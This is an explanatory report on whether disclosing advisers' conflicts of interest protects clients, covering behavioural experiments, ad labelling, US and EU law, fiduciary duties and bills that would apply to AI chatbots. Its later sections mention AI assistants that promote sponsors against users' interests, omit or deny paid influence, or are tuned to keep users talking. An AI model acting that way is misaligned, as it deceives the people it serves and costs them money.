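*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the best-known experiment on the subject, and Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. In the experiment, 147 students each played either a client, who guessed the value of jars of coins, or an adviser, who helped a client guess. Clients saw each of six jars for about ten seconds from about three feet away and earned up to $5 for an accurate guess. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Each adviser wrote down a suggested value, and the experimenter passed it to a client.

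Clients guessed how much money was in jars that held $18.16 on average. In one group, advisers earned more when the client guessed accurately. In the other two, they earned more the further the client guessed above the true value, up to $5.50. The researchers disclosed this conflict to clients in only one of those two groups, in large bold type directly under the advice.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
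|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Client's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the client's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Client's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings from the client's guess | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure made the advice $4.00 higher. Clients became more sceptical, guessing an average of $6.02 below the advice instead of $3.35, but this extra $2.67 was too small to offset the added exaggeration.

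With disclosure, high and low guesses cancelled out, so the average guess was almost perfect even though the typical client's guess was further from the truth than without disclosure. Students also tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice, and discounting it could make a guess worse. Cain therefore also compared clients' guesses with what advisers without a conflict privately believed. By that measure, disclosure raised the average error from $4.52 to $6.20. The evidence that clients lost money is a little weaker, because the fall in their earnings narrowly missed statistical significance.

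Cain and colleagues propose two explanations for the worse advice, strategic exaggeration and moral licensing. In strategic exaggeration, an adviser who wants the client to guess $20, and expects a warned client to subtract $4, suggests $24. In moral licensing, advisers feel freer to mislead a client who has received a warning.

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, acknowledge that strategic exaggeration is puzzling by itself, because an adviser who cared only about money would already exaggerate as much as was profitable, with or without disclosure. It makes more sense if advisers normally hold back and disclosure weakens that restraint, which moral licensing could explain.

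Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, tested the two explanations separately. According to Loewenstein and colleagues' summary, many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure exaggerated more, but a smaller group exaggerated less because they expected clients to dismiss obviously inflated advice. The evidence for moral licensing was stronger. People judged it less unethical to mislead a client if the adviser had disclosed the conflict first.

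### Repeating the experiment

Another experiment in the 2011 paper used houses in Pittsburgh instead of coins, and clients had more information about the houses. In Cain's dissertation, 261 participants estimated the sale prices of four houses. Each client kept the same adviser throughout, so an adviser could gain or lose a reputation. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,000, and those who had to write out a disclosure by hand $255,000. Clients again earned less with disclosure than without it.

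Sunita Sah repeated the experiment in 2019. FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in a register of replications, lists the replication as successful. Advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosing, but clients showed little or no sign of guessing higher, discounting the advice more or becoming less accurate. When Sah combined the two house experiments, clients were still financially worse off with disclosure.

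Other experiments found no such harm. In *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, deceptive advice and mistrust were equally common with and without disclosure, and advisers did not consider deception more acceptable after disclosing. An experiment on financial advice found that disclosure hurt the adviser but not the client. It found neither moral licensing nor strategic exaggeration.

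A few experiments found that disclosure improved advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to detect. In one, advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, and feedback after each round often showed clients that the adviser had lied. In another, clients could choose to penalise advisers, and the system then punished every adviser who had given bad advice. Real clients seldom have such feedback or penalties available, and many advisers are biased without lying.

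The objection is fair for a broker or a doctor, but it may be weaker for an AI assistant, because auditors can test an assistant repeatedly and publish the results. Disclosure might work better alongside that kind of feedback, though none of these experiments tested it with AI.

### Correcting for a known bias

Even clients who know the direction of a bias often fail to correct for it. In an unpublished experiment described in Cain's dissertation, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted their answer to be too high, some that it came from someone who wanted their answer to be too low, and others that it was a random number. The suggestions strongly influenced the students' answers, an effect psychologists call anchoring, and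 the warnings made no significant difference.

A second opinion can help, but only in demanding conditions. When Cain and colleagues gave people advice from one adviser with a conflict of interest and one without, people gave less weight to the biased advice. On closer analysis, this seemed to work only if people received both opinions at once, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that the conflicted advice was clearly biased.

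The value of a warning also depends on how well the client can manage without the adviser. In *Biased Advice*, Robertson (2010) repeated the clients' side of the coin experiment online, using photographs of jars and the average advice from the original study. Clients' estimates differed from the unconflicted advisers' by $3.56 with unbiased advice, $4.85 with a hidden conflict and $6.49 with a disclosed one. The clients who were told of the conflict also received more inflated advice, so the comparison doesn't show that the warning itself made them less accurate.

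Clients who received no advice misjudged the jars' true values by $11.65 on average, so ignoring a biased expert can be worse than trusting one. Robertson concludes that disclosure is more useful when the adviser knows little more than the client. By that reasoning, disclosure should help a traveller who can easily check fares elsewhere more than a patient who cannot judge a diagnosis.

### Pressure to follow advice after a disclosure

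Disclosure can also make clients follow advice that they trust less. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain asked members of the public, acting as clients, to choose between two die rolls, each with six possible prizes. The clients could see every prize, and 98% of people in a preliminary test preferred roll A. But advisers with a conflict of interest received a die roll of their own only if the client chose B. Some of these advisers had to write out a statement disclosing this.

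Most advisers with a conflict recommended option B. Among clients who received that recommendation, 53% followed it when the adviser said nothing about the conflict and 81% when the adviser disclosed it. Clients who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice, but they felt more pressured to help the adviser and more uncomfortable saying no.

Researchers call the pressure to follow advice after a disclosure the panhandler effect, because the disclosure works like a request for a favour. *Insinuation Anxiety* examines a related pressure, the fear that refusing the advice will look like an accusation of dishonesty.

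Sah and colleagues then varied who disclosed the conflict and where the client chose. The table shows the share of clients who followed a recommendation to take the worse roll:

| Experiment | No disclosure | Adviser discloses | Third party discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small prizes | 53% | 81% | – |
| Larger prizes | 36% | 82% | – |
| Third party compared with adviser | – | 84% | 52% |
| Same comparison, repeated with new clients | – | 92% | 72% if the adviser knew that the client knew, 47% if not |
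| Client chooses in private | 15% | 59% | – |
| Client chooses in front of the adviser | 28% | 88% | – |
| The same client can then reconsider alone | 28% | 50% | – |

Clients were about as distrustful when a third party told them about the payment as when the adviser did, but they felt less pressure to comply. Privacy and time to reconsider also helped, though disclosure still had a large effect on clients who chose in private. Many groups had a few dozen people or fewer, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The largest prize was worth only $50, and people might refuse a stranger more readily if a pension were at stake.

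An AI assistant should create less of this pressure, because the user types alone and the money goes to a company instead of a person waiting nearby. A label on the website is also closer to disclosure by a third party than to disclosure by the adviser. Still, a user who is attached to an assistant might be reluctant to refuse its advice, particularly if it said that bookings keep the service free.

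### Borrowers, patients and doctors

In 2004 two economists at the US Federal Trade Commission, James Lacko and Janis Pappalardo, tested a proposed rule requiring mortgage brokers to disclose their compensation. They asked more than 500 recent mortgage customers to compare loans. The disclosure led many to choose a more expensive loan, because they focused on the broker's compensation and overlooked the total cost. It also made people less likely to choose a broker's loan that cost no more than a direct lender's.

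Direct lenders also earn money from a loan, but the proposed rule did not cover them. Borrowers therefore saw no warning on a direct lender's loan, even when it was worse than a loan that carried one. Disclosing the commission on only one type of Indian insurance policy created a similar imbalance, although in that case the agents switched products.

Disclosure has had little effect on patients. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 90% of patients in cancer trials expressed little or no worry about researchers' financial ties to drug companies. Patients may even take a payment as a sign of a doctor's professional standing.

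Robertson describes two randomised experiments with mixed results. In the first, people were less willing to join a hypothetical drug trial if the researchers owned shares in a company with an interest in the trial, but a payment for each patient enrolled had no such effect. In the second, doctors read summaries of drug studies with and without a disclosed conflict of interest. The disclosure did not significantly change how likely they were to prescribe the drug, so medical training apparently did not help them discount the evidence.

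Several US laws require companies to report their payments to doctors publicly. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* summarises three studies of these laws. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions for antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, both branded and generic. A federal law had little effect on the average payment but led companies to pay fewer doctors larger amounts. In states that posted payments publicly, doctors who accepted less than $100 received less afterwards, while those who accepted more than $100 received more.

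One possible reason is that a doctor will give up a free lunch, but not a large consulting fee, to stay off a public list. The doctors who remain on the list may then have a stronger conflict than before. The fall in generic prescriptions in Massachusetts is also hard to interpret, because drug companies mainly promote brand-name drugs. Doctors may have prescribed less of everything, and the summary doesn't show whether patients were better off.

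### When the adviser can refuse the payment

Public registers can work even if no patient reads them, because doctors may turn down payments they would be embarrassed to report. Advisers in the coin and house experiments could not turn down payments. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) tested what happens when advisers can.

The client had to estimate how many dots in a 30-by-30 grid were filled after seeing nine of the 900 dots. The adviser knew the answer. In the first experiment, every adviser earned more if the client guessed too high. Disclosure again made the advice worse. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated by 92 dots on average, compared with 29 for those who did not.

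In the second experiment, advisers could choose to earn $5 if the client's estimate was within ten dots of the correct number, or $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. Without disclosure, 63% chose the $10 option, which gave them a conflict of interest, but only 33% did when they knew the client would learn of their choice.

With disclosure, 35% of clients gave an accurate estimate, compared with 14% without it, and clients' average earnings rose from $0.71 to $1.73. Advisers who refused the conflict earned $1.79 on average, compared with $3.33 for those who accepted it, and most gave ethical reasons for refusing. Those who accepted a conflict did not exaggerate more when they had to disclose it, perhaps because it is harder to excuse a conflict one has chosen.

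A third experiment let some advisers decide whether to disclose. The share of advisers who accepted the conflict of interest was 39% without disclosure, 16% with mandatory disclosure and 23% with voluntary disclosure. But the researchers told clients whenever an adviser had chosen not to disclose, and advisers knew this. Nondisclosure is much harder to notice in ordinary life, where a client may never wonder why an adviser has not mentioned commissions.

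This is the strongest experimental case for requiring AI companies to disclose payments. A booking website can choose to take the same commission from every airline, and it might do so if it had to publish its rates. But the advisers in these experiments were individuals who gave up only a few dollars. A company would weigh the damage to its reputation against much larger revenues, and if all its competitors accepted the same payments, disclosure would do little damage.

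### Labels on search ads and sponsored articles

Readers often fail to recognise paid content. Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans tested sponsored news articles in *Going Native* (2016), and only 17 of 242 readers identified the article as advertising. Readers were more likely to recognise it when the label used plain words such as "advertising" or "sponsored content" than when it used a vague phrase such as "brand voice". In a second experiment, which tracked eye movements, about 90% of readers looked at a label in the middle of the article, compared with 60% at the bottom and 40% at the top.

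Those results are evidence against the common practice of putting the label first, where readers may skip it. In *Blurred Lines* (2017), FTC staff showed 48 people search results and articles that contained ads. Many missed the ads in their original form, but clearer wording, larger text and better placement helped more of them recognise the ads. The sample is too small to give precise rates, but the changes were inexpensive.

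People can recognise an ad without becoming sceptical of it. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that a blogger's disclosure could make readers trust the blogger's expertise more, which made the post more persuasive. The effect weakened when readers stopped to think about what the disclosure meant. A short label read at a glance could therefore work partly as an endorsement.

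Taha and Petrocelli (2015), in *Disclosures About Disclosures*, suspected that people give advisers credit for volunteering a conflict. They found that people discounted the advice more when advisers also had to say that the law required the disclosure. "We must tell you that this hotel pays us" may therefore protect a client better than "We believe in transparency", which may make the client grateful.

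Labels can also discourage people from using good information. Holtz discusses a long-running experiment by Choi and colleagues in which a car-selling website in Asia showed customers balanced summaries of reviews and labelled some of them as written by AI. Compared with identical unlabelled summaries, the labelled ones increased engagement early in the search but reduced purchases later. Holtz cautions that the researchers compared many versions, which makes chance findings more likely. The experiment also tested disclosure of AI authorship rather than payment.

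### What the law requires

In the United States, the main rule is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive practices. Under the FTC's 2015 policy on deceptively formatted advertisements, an ad can break this rule if reasonable consumers would mistake it for independent content, even when everything in it is true. An AI recommendation that a seller has secretly bought fits that description well.

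In 2013, FTC staff also wrote to search engines asking them to put easily visible labels close to paid results. Services that read results aloud, they wrote, should speak the disclosure too. In a May 2023 post about generative AI, staff argued that people should know if a commercial relationship is steering an answer towards a product. Such advice shows how the agency might apply Section 5, but it doesn't bind companies as a law does.

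The European Union has a more specific rule. Since May 2022, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has prohibited businesses from answering a consumer's online search without clearly disclosing paid ads and payments made specifically for a higher ranking. The directive defines ranking as the prominence a business gives to products, whatever technology it uses. So if an assistant names a hotel first because the hotel has agreed to pay a higher commission, the recommendation seems to need a label.

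That rule may not cover an assistant that favours its developer's own products, or a commission that every airline pays at the same rate, because no airline has paid specifically for a better position. A general ban on misleading consumers could still apply in both cases, but a regulator would have to show that the company misled people in a way likely to affect their decisions.

The EU's Digital Services Act also requires online platforms to mark each ad, identify who paid for it and explain the main reasons a user is seeing it. The law defines platforms as services that store their users' content and spread it to the public, which doesn't fit an assistant writing a private answer very well. The transparency rules in the EU's AI Act can require a company to tell people that they are talking to an AI, but that doesn't reveal who is paying the company.

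### Labelling an AI answer

The first condition, that users notice the label, is easiest to meet when the ad has its own box. It is harder to meet when the ad is inside an answer. In Tang and colleagues' chatbot experiment, about half the participants missed the label below the text. The research on articles suggests putting the label next to the sponsored product's name. The AI company's software should add it automatically, because a model that writes its own disclosures may omit them or generate a denial that anyone paid.

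Users also need to understand the label, and they learn very little from "sponsored". A booking assistant could instead state who pays, how much and for which choice: "We must tell you that this airline pays us $135 if you book, and the other airline pays nothing." But this statement could mislead travellers if the assistant disclosed only some of its payments, as the mortgage experiment showed.

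Disclosure seems less likely to worsen an AI assistant's advice than a human adviser's. A model has no guilt for disclosure to relieve, although it may have learned from human writing that a warning excuses a harder sell. Researchers could test this by running the same conversations with and without a line in the system prompt about the website's disclosure label. Moral licensing could still affect the employees who write the prompt, who might ask for stronger promotion once lawyers had approved a label.

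The remaining condition is that readers discount the advice by the right amount, and a label cannot make this possible when the persuasion is in the answer itself. A reader can skip a separate ad and still have the whole answer. But when a sponsor has influenced the answer, the reader cannot tell which praise to ignore, and someone who sees a label next to the sponsor's hotel still won't learn about a better hotel that the assistant left out. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, labeling the promoted books left most of the chatbot's influence intact.

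Showing an unsponsored answer beside the sponsored one would let the user compare them, and people discounted biased advice best when they had something to compare it with. But a company that can produce the unsponsored answer could give the user only that one and sell ad space next to it.

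## Suitability, best-interest and fiduciary duties

A legal duty makes the adviser answerable for the recommendation itself, whereas a label only informs clients of a payment and leaves them to deal with it. US law has three main versions of this duty, which can lead to different answers in the same case.

Suppose a client has $100,000 to invest for 20 years and can choose between two funds that hold similar shares. One charges 0.1% a year, and the other charges 1.2% and passes some of that to the adviser. If the shares return 6% a year before fees, the cheaper fund grows to about $315,000 and the more expensive one to about $255,000.

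| Duty | What the adviser must do | Can the adviser recommend the 1.2% fund? |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability standard | Recommend only products that fit the client's circumstances | Usually, because both funds carry similar risks and fit the same clients |
| Best-interest standard | Also weigh costs and alternatives, and not put the adviser's interest first | Only for a reason that concerns the client, such as a real difference in what the funds hold |
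| Fiduciary duty | Serve the client's interest throughout the relationship, and either remove conflicts or obtain informed consent to them | Only for such a reason, which the adviser may have to review as time passes |

None of the three standards requires the adviser to pick the cheapest product. Suitability is weak against dominated products, because a product can fit the client and still be worse than an available alternative. The best-interest and fiduciary duties work best when the funds being compared are nearly identical. If the funds differ a little, an adviser can say that the expensive one has a better manager, and a regulator would find it hard to prove that the commission was the real reason.

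A fiduciary can also be expensive. An adviser who recommends the 0.1% fund and charges 1% of assets each year costs the client 1.1% a year, hardly less than the expensive fund. The client may get more help for the money, but the duty mainly protects against a biased choice of fund.

### Who owes which duty in the United States

Registered investment advisers owe a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. Brokers had to meet only the suitability standard until June 2020, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began applying Regulation Best Interest to their recommendations to retail clients.

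Under that regulation, brokers must consider the cost of what they recommend and compare it with reasonable alternatives their firm offers. They must disclose conflicts of interest in writing, and firms must have policies to limit incentives that could lead individual brokers to put themselves first. The regulation bans time-limited sales contests and quotas for particular investments. It permits commissions, and brokers don't have to monitor a client's account after the sale unless they have agreed to do so with the client.

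Many people are registered as both brokers and investment advisers, so they can owe the same client different duties on different accounts. Insurance agents fall mostly under state law.

Retirement savings have a further set of rules. A 1974 law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act, forbids fiduciaries to accept many kinds of conflicted payment unless an exemption applies. Under a test that the Labor Department adopted in 1975, someone who gives investment advice for a fee is a fiduciary only if the advice meets five conditions:

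1. It concerns the value of investments or whether to buy or sell them.
2. The adviser gives it regularly.
3. Both sides understand that this is the arrangement.
4. They expect it to be a primary basis for investment decisions.
5. It fits the particular needs of the retirement plan.

The second condition leaves a large gap. When a worker changes jobs, a broker may recommend moving $300,000 from the old employer's plan to an individual account that pays the broker. This could be the most important financial advice the worker ever gets, but it doesn't meet the condition if the broker gives it only once, because the condition requires regular advice.

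The Labor Department has tried twice to close the gap. It proposed a broader definition in April 2015 and issued the final rule a year later, according to InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities*. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2018, holding that the department had exceeded its powers, partly because the rule treated salespeople as fiduciaries when they had no special relationship of trust with their customers.

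The second attempt, in 2024, would have covered one-time advice to move money out of a workplace plan, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOL Restores Prior 401(k) Test After Biden Rule Axed* (2026) explains. Two federal courts in Texas suspended the rule before it took effect and issued final judgments against it in March 2026. The department then removed it from the federal rulebook, according to Simpson Thacher's *DOL Vacates the 2024 Retirement Security Rule* (2026).

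The 1975 test has officially applied again since 20 April 2026. The International Foundation of Employee Benefit Plans' *DOL Vacates 2024 Definition of an Investment Advice Fiduciary* (2026) reports that the Department of Labor says it has no current plans for a new rule but is considering whether to issue guidance. The department also withdrew its 2020 interpretation of the test, according to Groom Law Group's *DOL Rolls Back 2024 Fiduciary Rule and 2020 Interpretation of Five-Part Test*. Regulation Best Interest and the states' best-interest standards survived the rulings, according to InvestmentNews' *Texas court tosses Biden-era DOL fiduciary rule, handing win to industry groups* (2026).

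### Annuities under different state laws

Judges in some states have held that brokers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, while judges in others have not. Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025), in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, used this difference to measure the duty's effects. They studied individual sales of deferred annuities, insurance contracts that build up savings now and can pay an income later. To avoid comparing very different places, they looked at counties near the borders between states with different laws.

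The fiduciary duty raised clients' risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points a year, or $250 in the first year on a $100,000 annuity. That is about a quarter of the one-percentage-point loss that the White House attributed to conflicts of interest in retirement accounts, though the comparison is rough because the two figures cover different products.

The duty also reduced the number of affected firms entering the market by 16%. Critics of fiduciary rules have long warned of this, but the effect on clients depends on why the firms stayed away. If the duty cost every firm, say, $50,000 a year for lawyers and record-keeping, some small firms would close, but the others would have no new reason to recommend a better annuity. If it instead added $5,000 in expected legal claims to each bad sale, firms that made their money from bad sales would leave, and the rest would make fewer of them.

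Bhattacharya and colleagues modeled the market to separate these two effects and found evidence of both. In their simulations, the quality of advice kept improving as the duty became stricter. This is a prediction about laws stricter than any in the data, and it does not show how much advice people would lose if more firms left.

The data from existing laws are reassuring on that point. The number of firms fell, but Bhattacharya and colleagues reported in an earlier draft that the duty did not reduce the volume of annuities sold. That total could still hide a shift in sales from small savers to wealthier ones.

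### Annuity sales after the 2015 proposal

The Labor Department's first attempt at a rule, which the courts later struck down, provides a second test. In *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, Egan, Ge and Tang (2022) studied variable annuities, whose value depends on investments the client chooses. Insurers typically paid brokers higher commissions for selling more expensive annuities. Sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors' interests.

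After the department proposed the rule, sales of high-expense variable annuities fell by 52%. InvestmentNews reports that quarterly sales of all variable annuities fell 19%, from $32 billion to $26 billion, between early 2015 and early 2016.

Firms changed what they sold before the final rule appeared in April 2016, and so before they had any new legal duty. They may have been preparing for a rule they expected to last. They would probably have changed less if nobody had expected the proposal to survive.

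Total sales could have fallen for other reasons, since the rule affected the whole country at once and there were no unaffected states for comparison. The much steeper fall in sales of expensive products is harder to explain without the rule. Egan and colleagues also found that sales became more sensitive to the annuities' expenses, as we would expect if brokers were paying more attention to their clients' costs.

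The $6 billion shortfall in quarterly sales is harder to interpret than the stable volume in the state comparison. Some people may have avoided a bad product, while others may have missed out on a useful one or bought something else that paid brokers well. In India, agents who had to disclose their commission on one type of policy sold another type instead. Sales of variable annuities alone can't show whether US brokers did the same.

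Both studies nevertheless found that a stricter duty moved sales towards products better for clients. Neither measured the effect of Regulation Best Interest, which came later and is weaker than a full fiduciary duty.

### An oath with little punishment behind it

How well a duty protects clients also depends on whether advisers obey it. Weitzel and Kirchler cite a study of US financial advisers, who already had legal duties to their clients. It found that 7% had a record of misconduct between 2005 and 2015, and that the share was more than 15% at some of the largest firms.

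Since 2015, the Netherlands has also required every bank employee to take a personal oath to "make the customer's interests central" when weighing them against those of shareholders, employees and society. This is weaker than a fiduciary duty because the employee must balance several interests, and disciplinary rulings are rare.

In the audit of 201 Dutch bank branches described earlier, customers with €12,000 in savings asked about an €8,000 car loan. A Dutch budgeting institute recommended that someone in their position keep €3,800 for emergencies, which left €8,200, enough to buy the car without a loan.

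Weitzel and Kirchler divided the branches equally among three kinds of visit. A question about the purpose of the oath cut the share of advisers who favoured the loan from 46.3% in ordinary visits to 29.9%. With only 67 visits in each group, the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 33 percentage points.

In the remaining 67 visits, the customer complained that their own bank seemed to care more about profits than clients, then asked how the bank they were visiting protected its clients' interests. This question had no clear effect on whether advisers put the loan first.

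The oath may matter to advisers because they have sworn it personally, while a general question about customers' interests may get a stock answer. But advisers also reacted less strongly to the general question, averaging 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 4.0 for the oath question, so a more pointed general question might have worked better.

Before seeing the results, 122 Dutch specialists in regulation and policy predicted that both questions would help and that advisers would put the loan first in 63% of ordinary visits. A sample of ordinary working people made more accurate predictions on both points. Weitzel and Kirchler also cite an earlier audit in which an ethics training programme at a Dutch bank had no measurable effect on advice.

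The experiment shows that a specific reminder can help at the moment of a decision. It doesn't show whether the oath itself improved advice, because every adviser had taken it. The AI equivalent of such a reminder would be a line in the system prompt, and a general appeal is unreliable there too. In the flight tests, several models still promoted sponsors heavily when told to serve only the customer.

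### Software that already has a fiduciary duty

Robo-advisers are automated investment advisers that ask clients about their goals and choose a portfolio for them. In the United States, a company that runs one normally registers as an investment adviser and owes the same fiduciary duty as a firm with human advisers. Because the company owes the duty, applying it doesn't require deciding whether software can be loyal.

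A case against three Charles Schwab subsidiaries shows how the duty works. Schwab advertised a robo-adviser that charged no advisory fee, but the service kept part of each client's money in cash, which Schwab's bank lent at a higher interest rate than it paid the clients. The SEC found that from 2015 to 2018 Schwab did not tell clients that its own analyses showed holding that much cash would leave them worse off under most market conditions. In June 2022 Schwab agreed to pay $187 million without admitting or denying the findings.

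Schwab built its own interest into the portfolio, much as a developer could build a commercial preference into a model. No outside seller paid it a commission, and no individual adviser pushed a product. The SEC could still bring a case because Schwab was a registered adviser with a duty to its clients and had written down what holding cash in the portfolio would cost them.

Human advisers also keep their duties when they use AI. Misra (2026) writes in *5 acute AI compliance risks advisors face* that regulators are stressing advisory firms' fiduciary and disclosure obligations, and that human review of AI output is often the answer. A broker could not defend recommending the 1.2% fund by saying that a model suggested it.

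In July 2023 the SEC proposed requiring brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in the technology they used with investors, instead of only disclosing them. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Cohen Milstein's *Two Administrations, Two Divergent Approaches in Regulating Investment Advisors' AI Use* reports that the agency, under its current chairman, Paul Atkins, is examining whether firms have suitable procedures for monitoring AI.

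### Does a general chatbot count as an adviser?

The legal position of ChatGPT or Claude is much less clear. The 1940 Act broadly defines an investment adviser as someone in the business of giving advice about securities for compensation. A chatbot that tells a user to sell one fund and buy another gives that kind of advice. Its developer earns money from subscriptions or ads, but it is debatable whether that money counts as compensation for the advice.

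The Act also excludes genuine publishers. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the exclusion covered an investment newsletter that gave the same impersonal advice to all its readers. A chatbot that explains what an index fund is resembles that newsletter, but one that has information about a user's bank balance, debts and pension is harder to describe as a publisher.

AI companies are moving in that direction. BenefitsPRO's *ChatGPT to bring tailored financial guidance to the masses* (2026) reported in May that ChatGPT, which had offered only generic financial recommendations, would begin to tailor them. *Osaic's Shannon Reid warns against sharing bank data with ChatGPT* (Cohen, 2026) reported that Claude and Muse were also expanding into personal finance by November. Reid, president of a firm that supports financial advisers, called such products unregulated. Her firm competes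 with them for clients' attention, but she identified a real difference in legal duties.

Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee have asked the SEC to explain its view of investment advice from AI agents, and have raised the question of AI developers' accountability. Even if the SEC decided that a chatbot company was an investment adviser, the company's fiduciary duty would cover only advice on securities, not the same chatbot's recommendations of flights, hotels or payday loans.

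Britain has a similar gap. PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026) reports that the Financial Conduct Authority found more than a quarter of UK consumers trusted AI for financial advice, although such advice carries none of the usual protections. The Mills Review, which the regulator commissioned and published in July 2026, did not propose new rules specifically for AI or a wider definition of regulated advice. *Advice Without an Adviser* (Brinsa, 2026) criticises this as too patient. According to the review, existing rules are flexible enough, including a general duty on financial firms to deliver good outcomes for consumers. That may be true for a bank's chatbot, but those rules bind only firms the regulator already supervises.

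### Information fiduciaries

Legal scholars had proposed wider duties of loyalty for technology companies before chatbots became popular. Jack Balkin's *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) compared companies that collect personal data with doctors and lawyers. People depend on these professionals, reveal sensitive information to them and cannot easily check what they do with it. The law therefore requires professionals to use the information for their clients and not against them. Balkin argued that some online companies should have similar but narrower duties. They could still earn money from personal data, but not by manipulating or betraying the people who trusted them with it.

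Lina Khan and David Pozen made the best-known case against treating online companies as fiduciaries for their users in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Directors of a US company already owe a duty to the company and its shareholders. A second duty, to users, would conflict with the first whenever the company could earn more by working against users' interests. Khan and Pozen thought the conflict especially severe for companies such as Facebook, whose income depends on holding users' attention and selling it to advertisers. They also worried that a vague duty would make such companies look trustworthy and distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as breaking them up or restricting targeted advertising.

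Balkin replied that directors must obey the law even when breaking it would be more profitable, so a duty to users would take priority over shareholders' wishes. This seems right, since a brokerage also has shareholders and must still follow Regulation Best Interest. The other objection is harder to answer. The duty would change little if it allowed everything an advertising business depends on, but forbidding whatever conflicts with users' interests might rule out the business itself.

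In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog tried to make the duty more concrete. They proposed banning companies from designing products or processing data in ways that conflict with the best interests of people who trust them. More specific rules would cover activities such as personalising content or influencing behaviour. A court applying this duty would not have to decide whether a social network is like a doctor.

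This debate was mainly about personal data, but AI assistants fit the comparison with professionals better than social networks do, because people ask assistants what they should do and get an answer. A labelled ad below an answer it doesn't affect would not be disloyal. A hidden instruction to recommend a flight that costs $750 more makes the advice worse for the person who asked for it, and would breach almost any version of the duty. Training an assistant to keep users talking falls in between, because some users want a long conversation.

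### Bills that would create a duty

North Carolina lawmakers have come closest to writing this idea into law with a 2025 bill, Senate Bill 624. It would create a duty of loyalty and require chatbots that deal substantially with health information to obtain a licence. The bill was still in committee in March 2026, according to *Paging Dr. Chatbot* (2026).

A similar bill followed in May 2026, the North Carolina General Assembly's *AI Chatbots-Licensing, Safety, & Privacy* (2026), with wording close to Richards and Hartzog's proposal. It would forbid companies to design chatbots in ways that "significantly conflict with trusting parties' best interests". Separate clauses would forbid companies to influence users towards results against the users' own best interests, and would require loyalty when personalising content. The duty would apply to chatbot companies with more than $100,000 in annual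 revenue or more than 5,000 monthly users, which would include many small operators.

The bill could cover both the expensive flight and the expensive fund, depending on how a court reads its definition of best interests as those "affected by the entrustment of data, labor, or attention". A traveller entrusts a booking assistant with a destination and a budget, so a court could include the extra $750. It could also read the definition more narrowly, as mainly protecting privacy and emotional well-being, the subject of much of the bill. The word "significantly" could also be disputed, since a commission that adds $5 to a fare may not count, even if it affects millions of bookings.

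A state senator also drafted *Amendment House Bill 301* (North Carolina General Assembly, 2026), which would amend another bill to add a duty of loyalty for AI chatbots. Most other states have concentrated on children. Many of the state bills tracked in Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* would protect minors from manipulative features or extreme harms, and many of those failed in 2026.

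Other proposals use specific prohibitions instead of a general duty. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), model legislation for states, would ban companies from using a conversation to decide which product to advertise. This would make OpenAI's present method of matching ads to conversations illegal. The bill defines an advertisement to include any statement that promotes a product in exchange for payment to the chatbot company, which could cover a sponsored recommendation in the assistant's own answer as well as a labelled ad below it.

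Such a ban is easier to enforce than a duty of loyalty because nobody has to decide what was best for the user. It is also less precise. It would stop a useful ad for a cheaper flight but might not stop an assistant from favouring its developer's own subscription, because no outside company pays for that recommendation.

Winters and colleagues would also forbid a chatbot to imply that its advice comes from a certified financial fiduciary or planner, and would make companies liable for injuries their chatbots cause even if they took all reasonable care. *NY Bill Would Expand Liability For Chatbot Operators* (Keckley, 2026) describes a New York bill that would similarly impose liability when a chatbot gives advice reserved for licensed professionals. These rules can discourage a company from posing as an adviser, but they don't require an assistant that openly calls itself a chatbot to put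 the user's interests first.

### Whose duty it would be

A client who hires a fiduciary adviser usually knows which firm owes the duty. A traveller using a booking website may not know that its assistant runs on another company's model. That company's paying customer is the website, which may want something different from the traveller.

Lange's principle that each company is responsible for what it controls offers a workable way to divide the duty. The website would owe it for the system prompt, and the developer for any preference it had trained into the model. The North Carolina bill applies to companies that provide chatbot services to users, which seems to describe the website better than a developer that only supplies the model.

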